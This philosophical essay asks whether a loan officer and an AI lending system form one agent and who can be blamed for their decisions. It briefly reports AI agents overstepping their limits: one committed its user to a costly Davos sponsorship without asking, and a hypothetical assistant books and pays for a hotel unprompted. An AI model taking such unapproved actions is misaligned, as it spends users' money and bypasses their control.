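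The officer and the AI system can attach different meanings to a high score even when they have identical goals. Either meaning would work if both used it, but they fail because each follows a sensible rule that suits a different partner. Several pairs of strategies are equally good here, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave that problem for later work. A bank can deal with it more simply by telling officers what has changed before it installs an update.

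Differences in payoffs are a more serious problem. As Ui explains, better information never hurts a team whose members share a goal and use the information well, but it can hurt a team whose members have different goals. Suppose the AI system starts to show which files the bank will audit. An officer who wants only good loans can ignore this, but one who wants to close as many files as possible will check the audited files carefully and approve the others unread, so the extra information makes the bank's decisions worse.

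In the model, the robot's reward is by definition the human's actual reward, but a real AI system has whatever objective its training gave it. If the bank trained it to reproduce past approvals, it will reproduce old mistakes that neither the bank nor the officer wants. The model also has only one human. If the officer is willing to take more risk on first-time borrowers than the bank is, the AI system has no single human reward to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention extending the model to several people with competing goals as future research. Until the bank settles whose goal counts, their theorem doesn't apply to the lending team, however well its members cooperate.

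## Deciding whether the team is one agent, and of what kind

The lending team could pass every consistency check for a year and still not be an agent. To find out who or what is deciding, the regulator has to look at how the officer and the AI system work together. There are four main ways to describe such an arrangement:

| Description | Who acts | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A person using a tool | the person | She controls each step and decides what to do with the output |
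| An extended agent | the person, with the device as part of her | She thinks with the help of a device that doesn't act on its own |
| Two agents acting jointly | both of them | Each intends that they act together and fits its plans to the other's |
| A mixed group agent | an organisation, as well as its members | The whole has beliefs and goals of its own, and its members include humans and AI systems |

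More than one description can be true at once. For example, an officer may use a tool while belonging to a bank that is a group agent.

### A person using a tool

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) treats AI as a pure tool when the person using it keeps step-by-step control. The user gives it a specific input, gets a limited output and decides what to do with it, as with a calculator. The recommending version of the lending system fits this description if the officer compares the recommendation with the file and then decides for herself.

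The test concerns the working relationship, not the software, so the same program can be a tool for one officer but not for another. Yao also describes arrangements in which the AI determines what to do and the person carries it out. In one US court case, lawyers filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. An officer who signs every recommendation without reading it is in a similar position.

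But her lack of control doesn't make the AI system an agent, just as a faulty compass doesn't decide where to go when a hiker trusts it and stops judging the route.

### An extended agent

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that things outside a person's head, such as a notebook that someone uses in place of a failing memory, can be part of that person's mind. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Its example is a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and doesn't question the app's instructions when all seems well. She gets around the city very competently but could hardly navigate without the app.

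They distinguish a person coupled with a device, written A[E], from a collective of a person and an AI, written A+E. The difference depends on whether the device is autonomous. Collaboration needs at least two parties that can each act, and the app can't, so the driver isn't collaborating with it. She and the app together act autonomously, and the app can be a part of that whole because it isn't autonomous itself. A delivery robot acts on its own, so it could not be part of a person in this way.

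A device can do part of a person's thinking without being part of the agent. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions until he wears a helmet that detects them. They also imagine Reko, whose planning assistant arranges his days so thoroughly that his choices come from the device rather than from him. It seems natural to count the helmet as part of Riku the agent, but to see the assistant as suppressing Reko the agent. Telakivi and colleagues suggest starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever provides those capacities as part of the agent.

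This suggestion matches most people's intuitions about the two cases, but it means we have to know whether a device helps or harms someone's agency before we can say whether it is part of the agent. Calling the device part of the agent then can't explain why the person is or isn't in control. It is more useful for a regulator to ask directly whether the person still makes her own choices.

The loan officer and the AI system are not a good example of an extended agent. The officer can disagree with the system's recommendation and override it, whereas the driver treats the route on the screen as part of her own knowledge of the city. The bank also chooses the system's goal and can change it overnight. A translation program would be a better candidate. If the officer reads foreign payslips through it every day, she relies on it to see what they say instead of weighing its output against her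 own judgment.

### Two agents acting jointly

People can make the same movements with or without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example by the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park run to a shelter because it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the park might run to the shelter in the same way, but only the dancers are acting together. Most philosophers look for the difference in what the participants intend.

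Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds a shared intention out of individual ones. Suppose two people plan to travel to Boston together:

1. Each intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
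4. Each will keep this intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. Each is in a position to know all this about the other.

Bratman treats an intention as part of a plan that someone fills in over time, keeps consistent with other plans and doesn't reconsider without new information. A program that only returns a score has no such plan, but an AI system that schedules its own checks, waits for the officer to ring an employer and reschedules when she is late has something that works like one.

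Yao thinks that current AI systems only imitate shared intention, and that people who mistake the imitation for real shared intention check the AI's work less. One of his examples, from a *New York Times* report, is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He couldn't afford this and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The man and the agent had the same broad goal, but their detailed plans didn't fit together, and the agent never asked him about the sponsorship.

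One agent's failure to coordinate in the Davos case doesn't show that no AI system can. Bratman claims only that his five conditions are sufficient for joint action, though Yao presents them as necessary. Bratman allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role, so an AI system that doesn't meet one of his conditions might still act jointly with a person.

The regulator could therefore test whether the lending system behaves as a partner with a shared intention would. If the officer notes that she will ring the employer on Thursday, does the system hold the decision until then? If she stops work on the application, does the system stop too? If she needs a bank statement that only the system can open, does it send her the statement without being asked? The last question matches Bratman's point that someone who intends a joint trip has reason to help a companion struggling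 with the luggage. If the system passed such tests in situations its designers hadn't anticipated, it would be reasonable to say that it acts jointly with her, at least in a functional sense.

*Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) sets a stricter condition. People share an intention when, and only when, they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". Gina and Harry make such a commitment if she suggests going to the library this afternoon and he agrees. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) adds that people who act together have obligations to each other and need each other's agreement to leave early, even if their private goals conflict with the joint one.

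An AI system seems unable to meet this condition. An officer who abandons a file at lunchtime may wrong the applicant or the bank, but she doesn't seem to wrong the software, and she doesn't need its permission to leave. A message on her screen saying that she agreed to finish the file would only be a reminder from the bank.

Bratman replies that joint action doesn't always depend on obligations. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand, a novelist who praised selfishness, and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together, coordinating through their intentions and skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some people doubt that leaving a joint activity always requires the others' consent.

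Bratman's view is more useful for judging the lending team because the regulator can look for coordination in the system's logs. But Gilbert's account identifies something the officer lacks. She can hold a human colleague to a promise to check the papers, but she has no such claim on the AI system.

### Group agents and their members

Even if the officer and the AI system act jointly, they may not form a further agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change. Pettit identifies five elements of group agency:

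- **Flexible pursuit of goals.** The group can pursue its goals in a range of situations and after changes in its membership.
- **Acquiescence.** The members knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. They may have little choice, like workers whose only alternative is starvation.
- **An authorised voice.** The members accept guidance from something that speaks for the group, such as a spokesperson. This voice doesn't report what the group already thinks. What it says becomes the group's view because the members act on it.
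- **A constructed voice.** Most groups have no single person who decides everything, so they have to build a voice from the members' views. They might vote on each question, check the result against earlier votes and reject one of the votes if they conflict.
- **Commitment.** The group can make promises and accept that others will hold it to them. It can't excuse itself by saying that it was mistaken about its own intentions, because its voice determines what they are.

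The lending pair lacks most of these. If the AI system breaks down or the bank starts offering mortgages, the bank's procedures determine what happens next. The bank also speaks to the applicants and promises to lend. By Pettit's standard, the bank is a group agent and the officer is one of its members, but the officer and the AI system don't form a second group agent.

The acquiescence condition raises a problem for AI members. Pettit writes about groups of human beings, and he would hardly count people as members unless they foresaw that their work would contribute to the group's performance. A program that returns a score represents nothing about the bank. A more capable AI agent may represent what its output is for, but it is disputable whether this amounts to going along with the group.

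Pettit also discusses ant colonies, which behave like single agents although the ants follow more or less mechanical dispositions. He expects more from people because we can hold them responsible for their contributions. So an AI system that can't acquiesce might still help make up a group agent, as an ant helps make up a colony, without being a member in the sense that the officer is.

List believes in group agents because we need them to explain what firms and states do, much as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they need them to explain physical events. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree about what it should do, as long as we still need to treat it as an agent to explain its behaviour. List also thinks agency can exist in brains, computers and social organisations, and that new technology may blur the boundaries between them. On this view, a group agent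 could in principle consist of both people and machines.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that groups are never really agents. List and Pettit think that some groups have minds of their own, because a group can't always adopt its members' majority views without contradicting itself. Moen accepts that majority views can conflict but argues that individuals still control the result, since they choose which questions the group votes on and can misreport their views. Treating the group as an agent may still be a useful fiction, as when international relations scholars model what a country "wants".

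Moen's objection is convincing for the lending pair, whose decisions we can explain without treating the pair as a further agent. It is less convincing for a large bank. The bank's goals help us predict how it will lend after half its staff have left, even if we know nothing about their replacements. Moen could answer that the new staff will respond as individuals to the bank's rules and incentives. We could test this answer by comparing how well two people predict the bank's decisions, one who knows only how individual staff respond to those rules and incentives, and one who treats the bank as an agent.

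### Three criteria for a human-AI agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes criteria specifically for humans and AI. They can form a collective agent without any shared consciousness, it argues, if they have:

- **Goal alignment.** The human and the AI work towards the same goals. The AI doesn't have to understand human values, but it has to act on them reliably.
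- **Functional complementarity.** Each contributes something the other lacks, and together they can do what neither could do alone.
- **Stable interactivity.** They keep adjusting to each other and can recover when something goes wrong.

To form one agent, a team also needs continuous feedback in both directions, so that each member's thinking depends on the other's. If a doctor and an AI work separately and someone combines their diagnoses, the two don't form one agent, even if the results are excellent.

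One objection is that the criteria let in mere tools. A scholar may get a lot of help from Google and Wikipedia when writing a paper, but it would be absurd to conclude that their servers are part of her mind. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that a component counts only if it is inseparable from how the system works and the system can't process information without it. It adds that AI differs from a notebook because human feedback changes the AI and the AI's predictions change how the human thinks.

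The reply rules out notebooks, but it doesn't clearly rule out search engines, which also learn from their users and influence what those users read next. Being indispensable to a system isn't enough either, since the bank would also stop lending if its customer database failed. According to the paper, measuring this kind of integration is still a challenge, and its medical examples show the difficulty. It describes diagnostic AI as not fully integrated with doctors, because the AI can't understand a patient's emotions or circumstances, but later uses a radiologist and an AI as an example of successful integration.

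Another objection is that AI lacks practical reason, the ability to decide what to do based on values and experience. For example, a sentencing program can calculate the risk of reoffending, but critics say it can't appreciate a defendant's remorse. The paper answers that human judges also have to infer whether remorse is sincere, and that their inferences can be biased. It adds that members of a collective agent must coordinate reliably but don't have to share experiences, and that the human can supply the practical reason.

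This is a good answer to the view that every part of an agent must be able to reason about values, since brain cells can't do that either. But if the human supplies all the practical reason, we need further grounds for saying that the human and the AI decide together, because the human may simply be deciding alone with good information. And if the officer has stopped judging the files for herself, perhaps neither she nor the AI is supplying any practical reason.

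The paper suggests that drones in a flood rescue show genuine agency if they depart from a preset plan in order to evacuate people first, because they adapt to the situation. But if an AI agent changed its intermediate goals without checking with the user, Yao would call this "autonomous drift" and treat it as a breakdown of cooperation. The same behaviour could therefore count for or against treating the team as a single agent. To decide, we would need to know whether the human operators had accepted that the drones might change the plan, and whether they could follow and correct what the drones were doing.

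### When an AI system is a member

A group agent can use AI without having any AI members. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, considers people who write a text with the help of an algorithm. He applies the philosopher Stephanie Collins's criteria for group agency, which require a group to have a procedure for making consistent decisions. Its members must be agents who influence those decisions, commit to following them and get enough information to do so. Ferreira argues that the writers and the algorithm can together meet the criteria, but that anyone who doubts this can treat the algorithm as one of the group's resources and still count the group as an agent.

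Treating AI as a resource rather than as a member is safer when the AI can't commit itself to anything, but awkward when AI systems do nearly all of an organisation's work. The philosopher Dylan Brown points out that a rule for membership can be too broad or too narrow. If every machine that contributes to a group is a member, then even a bank's printers are members. But a rule that excludes any AI without consciousness would leave a bank run almost entirely by such systems with almost no members, even though it still grants thousands of loans.

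Brown proposes that an AI system is a member of a group if its role gives it the power to make decisions or commitments that count as the group's own, even if it isn't conscious and has no moral capacities. Under this rule, a lending system that only makes recommendations is not a member of the bank. It would become one if the bank let it approve loans and treated its approvals as binding. This change would make a practical difference to applicants, who can rely on an approval but not on a recommendation that only the loan officer sees.

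A vending machine is a hard case for Brown's rule. When it accepts a coin, its owner has sold a drink, so the machine seems to have made a commitment on the owner's behalf. Requiring members to meet List's three conditions for agency as well would exclude the vending machine. But it might also exclude a simple program that approves every loan application above a fixed score, even though that program commits the bank to far more money. Anyone using the rule should therefore say whether a member only has to hold a certain office or must also be an agent.

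### Applying the questions to three cases

The positions lead to six questions:

1. Who controls each step?
2. Does the person think through the device, or does she weigh its output as a second opinion?
3. Does the AI system keep a plan and adjust it when the person changes hers?
4. Would the whole keep pursuing its goals if the circumstances, staff or software changed?
5. Could we predict its decisions just as well from its members and rules alone?
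6. Does any AI system's output count as the organisation's decision without a human approving it?

Three teams serve as examples here: the lending pair, a driver with a navigation app, and a credit department with four people and sixty AI agents. Some of the department's agents collect documents, estimate repayment or check papers. One sends back new decisions that conflict with old ones. Another approves loans of up to €5,000 on its own.

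| Question | Lending pair | Credit department | Driver with app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | the officer, if she reads the files | spread across people and AI agents | the driver |
| Thinking through the device | no | no | yes, if she relies on it habitually |
| Adjusting plans | a little, if they exchange evidence | yes, for some agents | no, it only recalculates the route |
| Lasting goals | the bank's | possibly its own | the driver's |
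| Predictable from the parts | yes | perhaps not | yes |
| AI decides for the organisation | no | yes, on small loans | no |
| Best description | tool use or limited joint action | possibly a mixed group agent | extended agent |

In the lending pair, the officer is using a tool if the AI system only makes recommendations and the officer decides. If the two exchange evidence about a mismatched payslip and each adjusts to what the other finds, they may be acting jointly in Bratman's sense. Neither arrangement makes them a group agent. If the bank replaces the officer with a stricter one, the pair will refuse more loans, and the change of officer can explain why.

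**The credit department** is a better candidate for a single agent. Suppose its head retires, the bank replaces half of the AI models and more borrowers start to default. If the department still tightens its lending enough to keep losses on target, without being told how, we can predict this more easily from its goal than from a list of its members. The AI agent that sends back conflicting decisions helps construct the department's voice. The one that approves small loans is a member by Brown's rule, while those that only collect documents are resources.

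The regulator could check this with test files. One analyst would treat the department as a single agent and predict its decisions after an invented rise in interest rates. Another would predict the same decisions using only what is known about each person and AI agent. If the second analyst does just as well, there is little reason to think the department is a group agent.

Other findings could count against it. If the head of the department makes every important decision, the department may be one person acting with other people's help, as Pettit says of groups with a dictator. If the AI agents share data but have no common goal, they are many agents rather than one. And if the department only applies rules that the bank has set, the bank is the group agent, not the department.

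A driver and her navigation app form an extended agent if she can no longer find her way without it, but a tourist who checks the same app once is only using a tool. A self-driving car couldn't be part of the driver because it acts on its own.

The right description can also change during a single task. Yao applies his categories to stages of an interaction rather than to the whole. Suppose the driver's app gains an assistant that can make bookings. She follows the app's directions for three hours as usual, but when roadworks delay her, the assistant books and pays for a hotel without asking. The driver and the app chose the route as one extended agent, but the assistant booked the hotel by itself.

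## Deciding whether the team itself can be blamed

Being a group agent would not by itself make the credit department, with its four people and sixty AI agents, a fair target for blame. A dog is an agent too, but as the philosopher David Storrs-Fox points out in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, most people wouldn't call it guilty of dirtying a carpet, because it can't grasp moral matters. So the regulator has to ask what else an agent needs before anyone can reasonably blame it, and whether a group of people and AI systems can have it.

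Philosophers disagree about whether even an ordinary company can be blamed. In August 2026, Fourie still described the moral agency of corporations and states as contested, with List on one side and the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä on the other.

### What an agent needs before anyone can blame it

List and Pettit's term for an agent that we can reasonably blame or praise is "fit to be held responsible". They set three conditions, which Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives under the names that Pettit chose:

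- **Value relevance.** The agent acts for itself and faces a choice in which it may do harm or good.
- **Value judgement.** It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options.
- **Value sensitivity.** It has the control it needs to choose between them.

The officer handling the file of the man whose sister defaulted faces a morally significant choice, because a refusal would penalise him for something he didn't do. She can judge that choice only if the system shows her why it recommends refusal, and she controls it only if the bank lets her override the recommendation. In his own later version of the conditions, List counts an agent as informed if it has reasonable access to the facts. The officer is therefore still fit to bear blame if she could have opened the list of reasons but never did, but not if the bank hid the reasons from her.

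An agent that meets the conditions may still have done nothing wrong. Fitness only makes it the kind of thing that could be guilty.

List thinks that some companies meet the conditions. A company with a compliance department or an ethics committee can judge what it may do and act on that judgment. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that other people can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. The man could write to the bank that a sister's default is no reason to refuse her brother, and the bank could defend the rule or drop it. He can write to the officer or the bank, but not to the lending pair. Even if the pair were an agent, it would be hard to show that it can judge its options as a pair.

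A sceptic may say that the bank understands the letter only because someone who works there does. List accepts that this may be true, but he thinks it makes no difference how a company comes to respond to reasons, as long as it does. Much of the disagreement about mixed groups depends on whether he is right.

### The case for blaming the whole

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) argues that responsibility for an act lies with whoever or whatever carried it out, which is often more than a person. His opening example is Eurotransplant, which uses a computer system to rank patients waiting for donor organs by compatibility, age, waiting time and other factors. Hanson argues that if the people and the computers can produce the ranking only together, then the agent is the two combined, which he calls an extended agency. He doesn't claim that the computers are responsible by themselves.

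Hanson defends this view with the example of a murder in which one person provokes the victim into chasing him into the street and another runs the victim down with a car. He agrees that only the two people knew what they were doing and were free not to do it. But he thinks this isn't enough to make them responsible, since nobody can be responsible for running someone down unless it happened. It couldn't have happened without the car, so he concludes that the people and the car are responsible as a whole.

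This doesn't follow, because the murder also couldn't have happened without the victim, who ran into the street, and nobody would count him as part of the party that killed him. Hanson allows us to ignore things that are constant, such as gravity, or that make little difference, such as the make of the car, but the victim is neither. So being necessary for a deed doesn't make something part of the responsible party. Likewise, the bank can't refuse a loan unless someone applies, but the applicant doesn't share responsibility for the refusal. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, had made a similar objection to an earlier paper of Hanson's, which spread responsibility among the people and the objects. Giere objected that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

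Hanson also appeals to degrees of responsibility. A woman has a small responsibility when she rides a bicycle, a larger one when she drives a car, and an enormous one if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same careful person each time, so Hanson thinks we need three different extended agencies to explain the difference. But the amount of harm her choices could do explains it just as well, and we can still hold only her responsible.

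Hanson's argument from complexity is harder to dismiss. He describes Tierra, a program that began with a self-copying digital creature made of 80 instructions. Without further human help, its descendants evolved into parasites and into hosts that were immune to them, and the programmer couldn't predict any of it. If a system like Eurotransplant's learned this way, we might never be able to separate what the people contributed from what the machine did, and Hanson thinks we would then have to hold the whole responsible. A regulator may well face this difficulty, but it only means that the regulator lacks evidence about who did what. If two suspects accuse each other and the police can't tell which one fired, we don't conclude that the pair is itself guilty.

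Hanson replies that we treat a single person as a whole for the same practical reason, without working out how much of her behavior comes from her genes and how much from her childhood. But a person as a whole can understand what she has done, and nobody has shown that an officer and her software together can understand anything that the officer doesn't.

He does give a good answer to the common objection that nobody can punish a machine. Criminal courts often decide guilt first and the penalty in a separate phase, so guilt can't depend on the penalty. Some penalties also work by breaking up a combination of person and machine, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence. A regulator who bars the bank from using its AI system for lending does something similar. So a sanction can suit such a combination, but the combination needn't be guilty for the sanction to make sense.

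Telakivi and colleagues ask the more useful question of how a device affects the responsibility of the person coupled with it. They argue that the device can strengthen her as a moral agent, but can also undermine her autonomy and so reduce her responsibility.

List's case for blaming the group as a whole begins with harms for which the individuals' blame adds up to too little. He argues that members of a group agent share responsibility for its actions only if they played certain roles, such as carrying out the action knowingly and freely, authorising it as directors or owners, or designing the organisation. Storrs-Fox illustrates the shortfall with the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many of the people involved may each deserve only a little blame, because they contributed little,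 worked under pressure or only partly understood the situation. If the state and the health service are agents that can themselves be blamed, they can bear the rest of the blame.

List extends the argument to AI systems. Parents make their children who they are, but we don't usually blame them for what their grown-up children do. Similarly, he argues, the designers of a sufficiently autonomous system aren't automatically responsible for everything it does.

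But List also warns that a responsibility gap doesn't by itself prove that some other agent is responsible. A hurricane may cause huge damage for which hardly anyone is responsible, and the hurricane isn't responsible either. A gap gives the regulator a reason to look for another responsible agent, and the fitness conditions determine whether there is one. So the regulator can't conclude that the lending team is to blame for the wrongful refusals just because the officer and the managers each deserve so little blame.

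### Whether an engineered past excuses a machine

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to reflect on their own values. Engineers can reply that they will add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), avoid this reply by granting robots every such capacity for the sake of argument. Their objection concerns how the robots would have acquired them.

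Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history. In one of his examples, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day. Her psychological twin has the same values and abilities, but has them because someone manipulated her. Mele would call Ann autonomous but not the twin. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like the twin, because engineers gave it its values and abilities.

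One objection is that nobody chooses their own upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After years of killing, he begins to doubt his actions, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine such a story about a robot. But this question concerns what robots can do, and their argument was supposed to apply even to robots with all the relevant capacities. If a robot could reject its makers' values as thoroughly as the son rejected his father's, it would be much less clear why its origin should excuse it.

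Courtenage makes a similar argument but specifies more exactly which kind of influence excuses someone. Suppose a manipulator secretly leaves a man free to do only things that hurt his neighbour. If the man wants to hurt his neighbour anyway and chooses how, he is still responsible. But if the manipulator alters the man's mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything else, he isn't responsible. The bank's lending policy limits the officer's options but leaves her values alone, so its influence is of the first, milder kind. Courtenage thinks a machine's design determines what it wants, much as the manipulator does when he alters the man's mind.

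He thinks adding randomness to a machine wouldn't free it, because the randomness would be part of the design. Letting it rewrite its own code wouldn't either, because it would choose the changes by standards its designers gave it. But he admits that a very general design, such as a robot that has to learn how to make people happy, might leave enough freedom for responsibility. He doesn't say how general the design would have to be. This matters for AI agents that can do many kinds of work, because their makers specify much less of what they do than the makers of a credit-scoring system would.

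### Whether the excuse covers a team

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be even partly responsible. They also argue that humans and robots can't together form a morally responsible hybrid agent.

Even if they are right about robots, the conclusion about hybrids doesn't follow, because a whole can have abilities that some of its parts lack. Courtenage argues that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that it isn't total in a company run by people. Like a robot, a company has a design, set out in its charter and policies, that influences what it wants. But the people on its board can change its goals because of beliefs that didn't come from that design. If a bank replaces half its staff with AI agents, the remaining people can still change its goals, so the same reasoning should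 apply.

The claim that robots can't be partly responsible doesn't settle whether the team itself can be blamed either, because it means only that the AI system bears no share of the blame. Hakli and Mäkelä cite Hanson as holding robots partly responsible, but in the 2009 paper Hanson says explicitly that the nonhuman parts are not responsible in their own right.

One could extend the argument from robots to hybrids by adding the premise that groups are never responsible in their own right. Hakli and Mäkelä defended this premise in 2016. They argued that a group's members choose its purpose and its way of making decisions, and that the group acts only through what its members intentionally do, so the members keep control and are ultimately responsible. If this is correct, hybrids can't be responsible, but neither can a bank staffed entirely by people, so the robots' engineered history isn't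 the reason.

The premise also fits mixed groups less well than human ones. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that human groups always remain under their members' control, while a robot may at some point act without continuous human control. For example, when an AI agent approves a loan that no human reviews, no human intentionally makes that decision.

Neither the people nor the machines in a mixed group separately control some of its decisions, such as a loan that results only from how the bank combines their answers. A rule that people answer for whatever they control, and that nobody in the group answers for what the machines do, doesn't cover these decisions. The argument about robots therefore extends to hybrids only for someone who already denies that groups can be responsible, or who can trace every decision of a mixed group to one of its members.

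### Bringing moral grasp to bear

Storrs-Fox holds that mixed groups can be culpable, but only if they have moral grasp, the capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them. He cites the common view that AI systems lack this capacity, at least now and in the near future. A company of people can have it through its members. At Boeing, for example, employees might recognise that the company had wrongly put profit first, and the company could act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. If AI agents took over many of Boeing's jobs, the remaining people could still provide moral grasp.

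On Storrs-Fox's view, we can blame an agent for an act only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that act. A mixed group meets this condition only if humans with such understanding play a suitable part in producing the act, so it isn't enough for them to be somewhere in the organisation.

The same bank may therefore be culpable for one refusal and not for another. If an officer who can stop the system sees that it would refuse a man because of his sister's default, the bank could have applied moral understanding to the decision. If an AI agent instead refuses him overnight and sends the letter before anyone arrives at work, the decency of the bank's staff cannot affect that refusal.

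Storrs-Fox argues that we often can't leave out the AI agents and blame the humans as a group, because the humans alone often aren't a group agent. The left-handed members of a university, for example, are each agents, but together they have no goals and take no actions as left-handers, because only the university coordinates them. If AI agents took over the jobs of all the right-handed members, the left-handed ones still wouldn't be a group agent. Similarly, in a bank where people deal with each other mainly through AI agents, the only group agent may be the one that includes both the humans and the AI agents.

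This argument is convincing for staff who are scattered among the AI agents. It doesn't apply to the four people in the credit department if they meet every Monday to set department policy. They would then have goals and a decision procedure of their own, and the regulator could treat them as a committee.

Dylan Brown, who proposed the rule for when an AI system is a member of a group, argues that a group can't have a moral property that none of its members has. A mixed group has such a property only if morally capable members are suitably distributed across the relevant roles and remain connected to what the group does. This applies to obligations and rights as well as blame. A bank without suitably placed people therefore couldn't be blamed for treating the man unfairly, and it would also have had no moral obligation to treat him fairly. Brown could soften this consequence by saying that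 the people who set up the bank had obligations to its applicants.

List's view is more permissive. He thinks different mechanisms can let an agent respond to moral reasons, and that electronic hardware is no obstacle in principle. On his view, a department made up only of AI agents could be culpable if it could judge its choices, answer objections and change course. On Brown's view, it could be culpable only if some of the agents were themselves morally capable.

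The disagreement is about what moral grasp involves. If it is only the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons, future AI systems might have it, and a mixed group might one day not need its human members in order to be culpable. But it might also require experience. Courtenage reports that the philosopher Stephanie Collins requires an awareness that one will do wrong, which machines lack and which a group can have only through its human members.

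Courtenage objects that we blame companies all the time, although we know that a company isn't conscious. But every company people have blamed so far has had conscious members, so this practice can't show that a company without any could be culpable. People have also rated AI's moral advice highly, but this can't settle the question either, because they were rating the answers and not what, if anything, the AI understands.

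### The human who can stop the machine

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks we can usually find a responsible human without blaming the team as a whole. An automated car is a fairly sophisticated agent because it pursues a destination, follows traffic rules and gives way to a supervisor who can stop or correct it. But it can't defend its actions or respond to criticism as a responsible adult can.

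The machine also doesn't act alone. Nyholm compares it to a small child raking leaves because a parent asked her to. The parent chose the goal and watches how the child does the work, so the two act together even though the child does most of it. A child who decides to play with her own toys acts individually, even if a parent is watching. People choose the goals of automated cars and military robots, so these machines are like the child with the rake.

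Nyholm uses the example of an adult and a child robbing a bank to work out who is responsible in such a partnership. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. In the same way, he argues, the human who initiates, supervises and can stop a machine is responsible for what it does.

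Several people may fit this description to some extent, so Nyholm suggests asking:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the machine operating?
2. Who can start it, take over from it or stop it?
3. Whose preferences does it follow?
4. Who is best placed to observe what it does?
5. Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

Nyholm adds that responsibility also depends on ownership and a person's role. In 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility after one of its test cars hit a bus. That year, a man died because his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, failed to detect a truck, and Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Under Nyholm's model, Tesla's position holds if the driver is actively supervising, but responsibility shifts towards the engineers if they monitor the car and keep updating it.

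But someone who can stop a machine in principle may have no realistic chance to do so. Nyholm discusses an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that we can't fairly expect drivers to stay attentive enough to prevent them. An officer with two minutes for each file is in a similar position. She can be the responsible partner only if she meets the conditions for effective oversight, including having enough information and attention. Otherwise a company could escape blame by giving someone a stop button she has no realistic chance to use.

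Like List, Nyholm doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses anyone. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it causes, even though she couldn't have predicted it. But he concedes that losing control of a machine altogether could create real responsibility gaps, and he urges people to build only machines they can control, update or at least stop.

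de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that gaps remain a justified worry even while people keep control, because several people may be involved without any obvious collaboration among them. At the bank, the officer may be able to stop a refusal, the credit department's preferences may determine the recommendations, and only the supplier may understand the model. Nyholm's questions would then point to three different parties, and he admits that he has no general method for weighing their shares.

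### The loan that neither member would have granted

When the AI system decides the question about repayment and the officer decides the question about the papers, the bank's rule can lead to a loan that both would have refused. Suppose the officer doubted that the applicant would repay, because his employer had told her that the job would end in March. The borrower then loses his job, defaults and has to give up the car he pledged as security.

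Perhaps nobody did anything wrong. In the earlier example, if the members were very accurate on their own questions, the chance that an applicant met both conditions was 79%. A careful person with the same evidence might then have granted the loan, and we wouldn't blame her for the default. There would be no responsibility gap either, since a gap exists only if a human who had done the same would have been responsible. But if the members were only moderately accurate, the chance was 32%, and granting the loan was a mistake that a careful lender would have avoided.

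In that case, Hanson would hold the officer and the AI system responsible together. This verdict gives nobody a reason to act differently, because the pair can consider the criticism only through the officer. For List, the pair can't be held responsible, but the bank may be, since it can judge and change its rule. Hakli and Mäkelä would consider only the people and what each of them controlled.

For Nyholm, Storrs-Fox and Brown, a lot depends on whether the officer could have stopped the loan. If she could, she is the supervising partner in Nyholm's sense and deserves some blame for ignoring what the employer told her. The bank would also meet Storrs-Fox's condition, since a human who understood the danger to the borrower could have prevented the loan. The officer would also be suitably placed on Brown's view.

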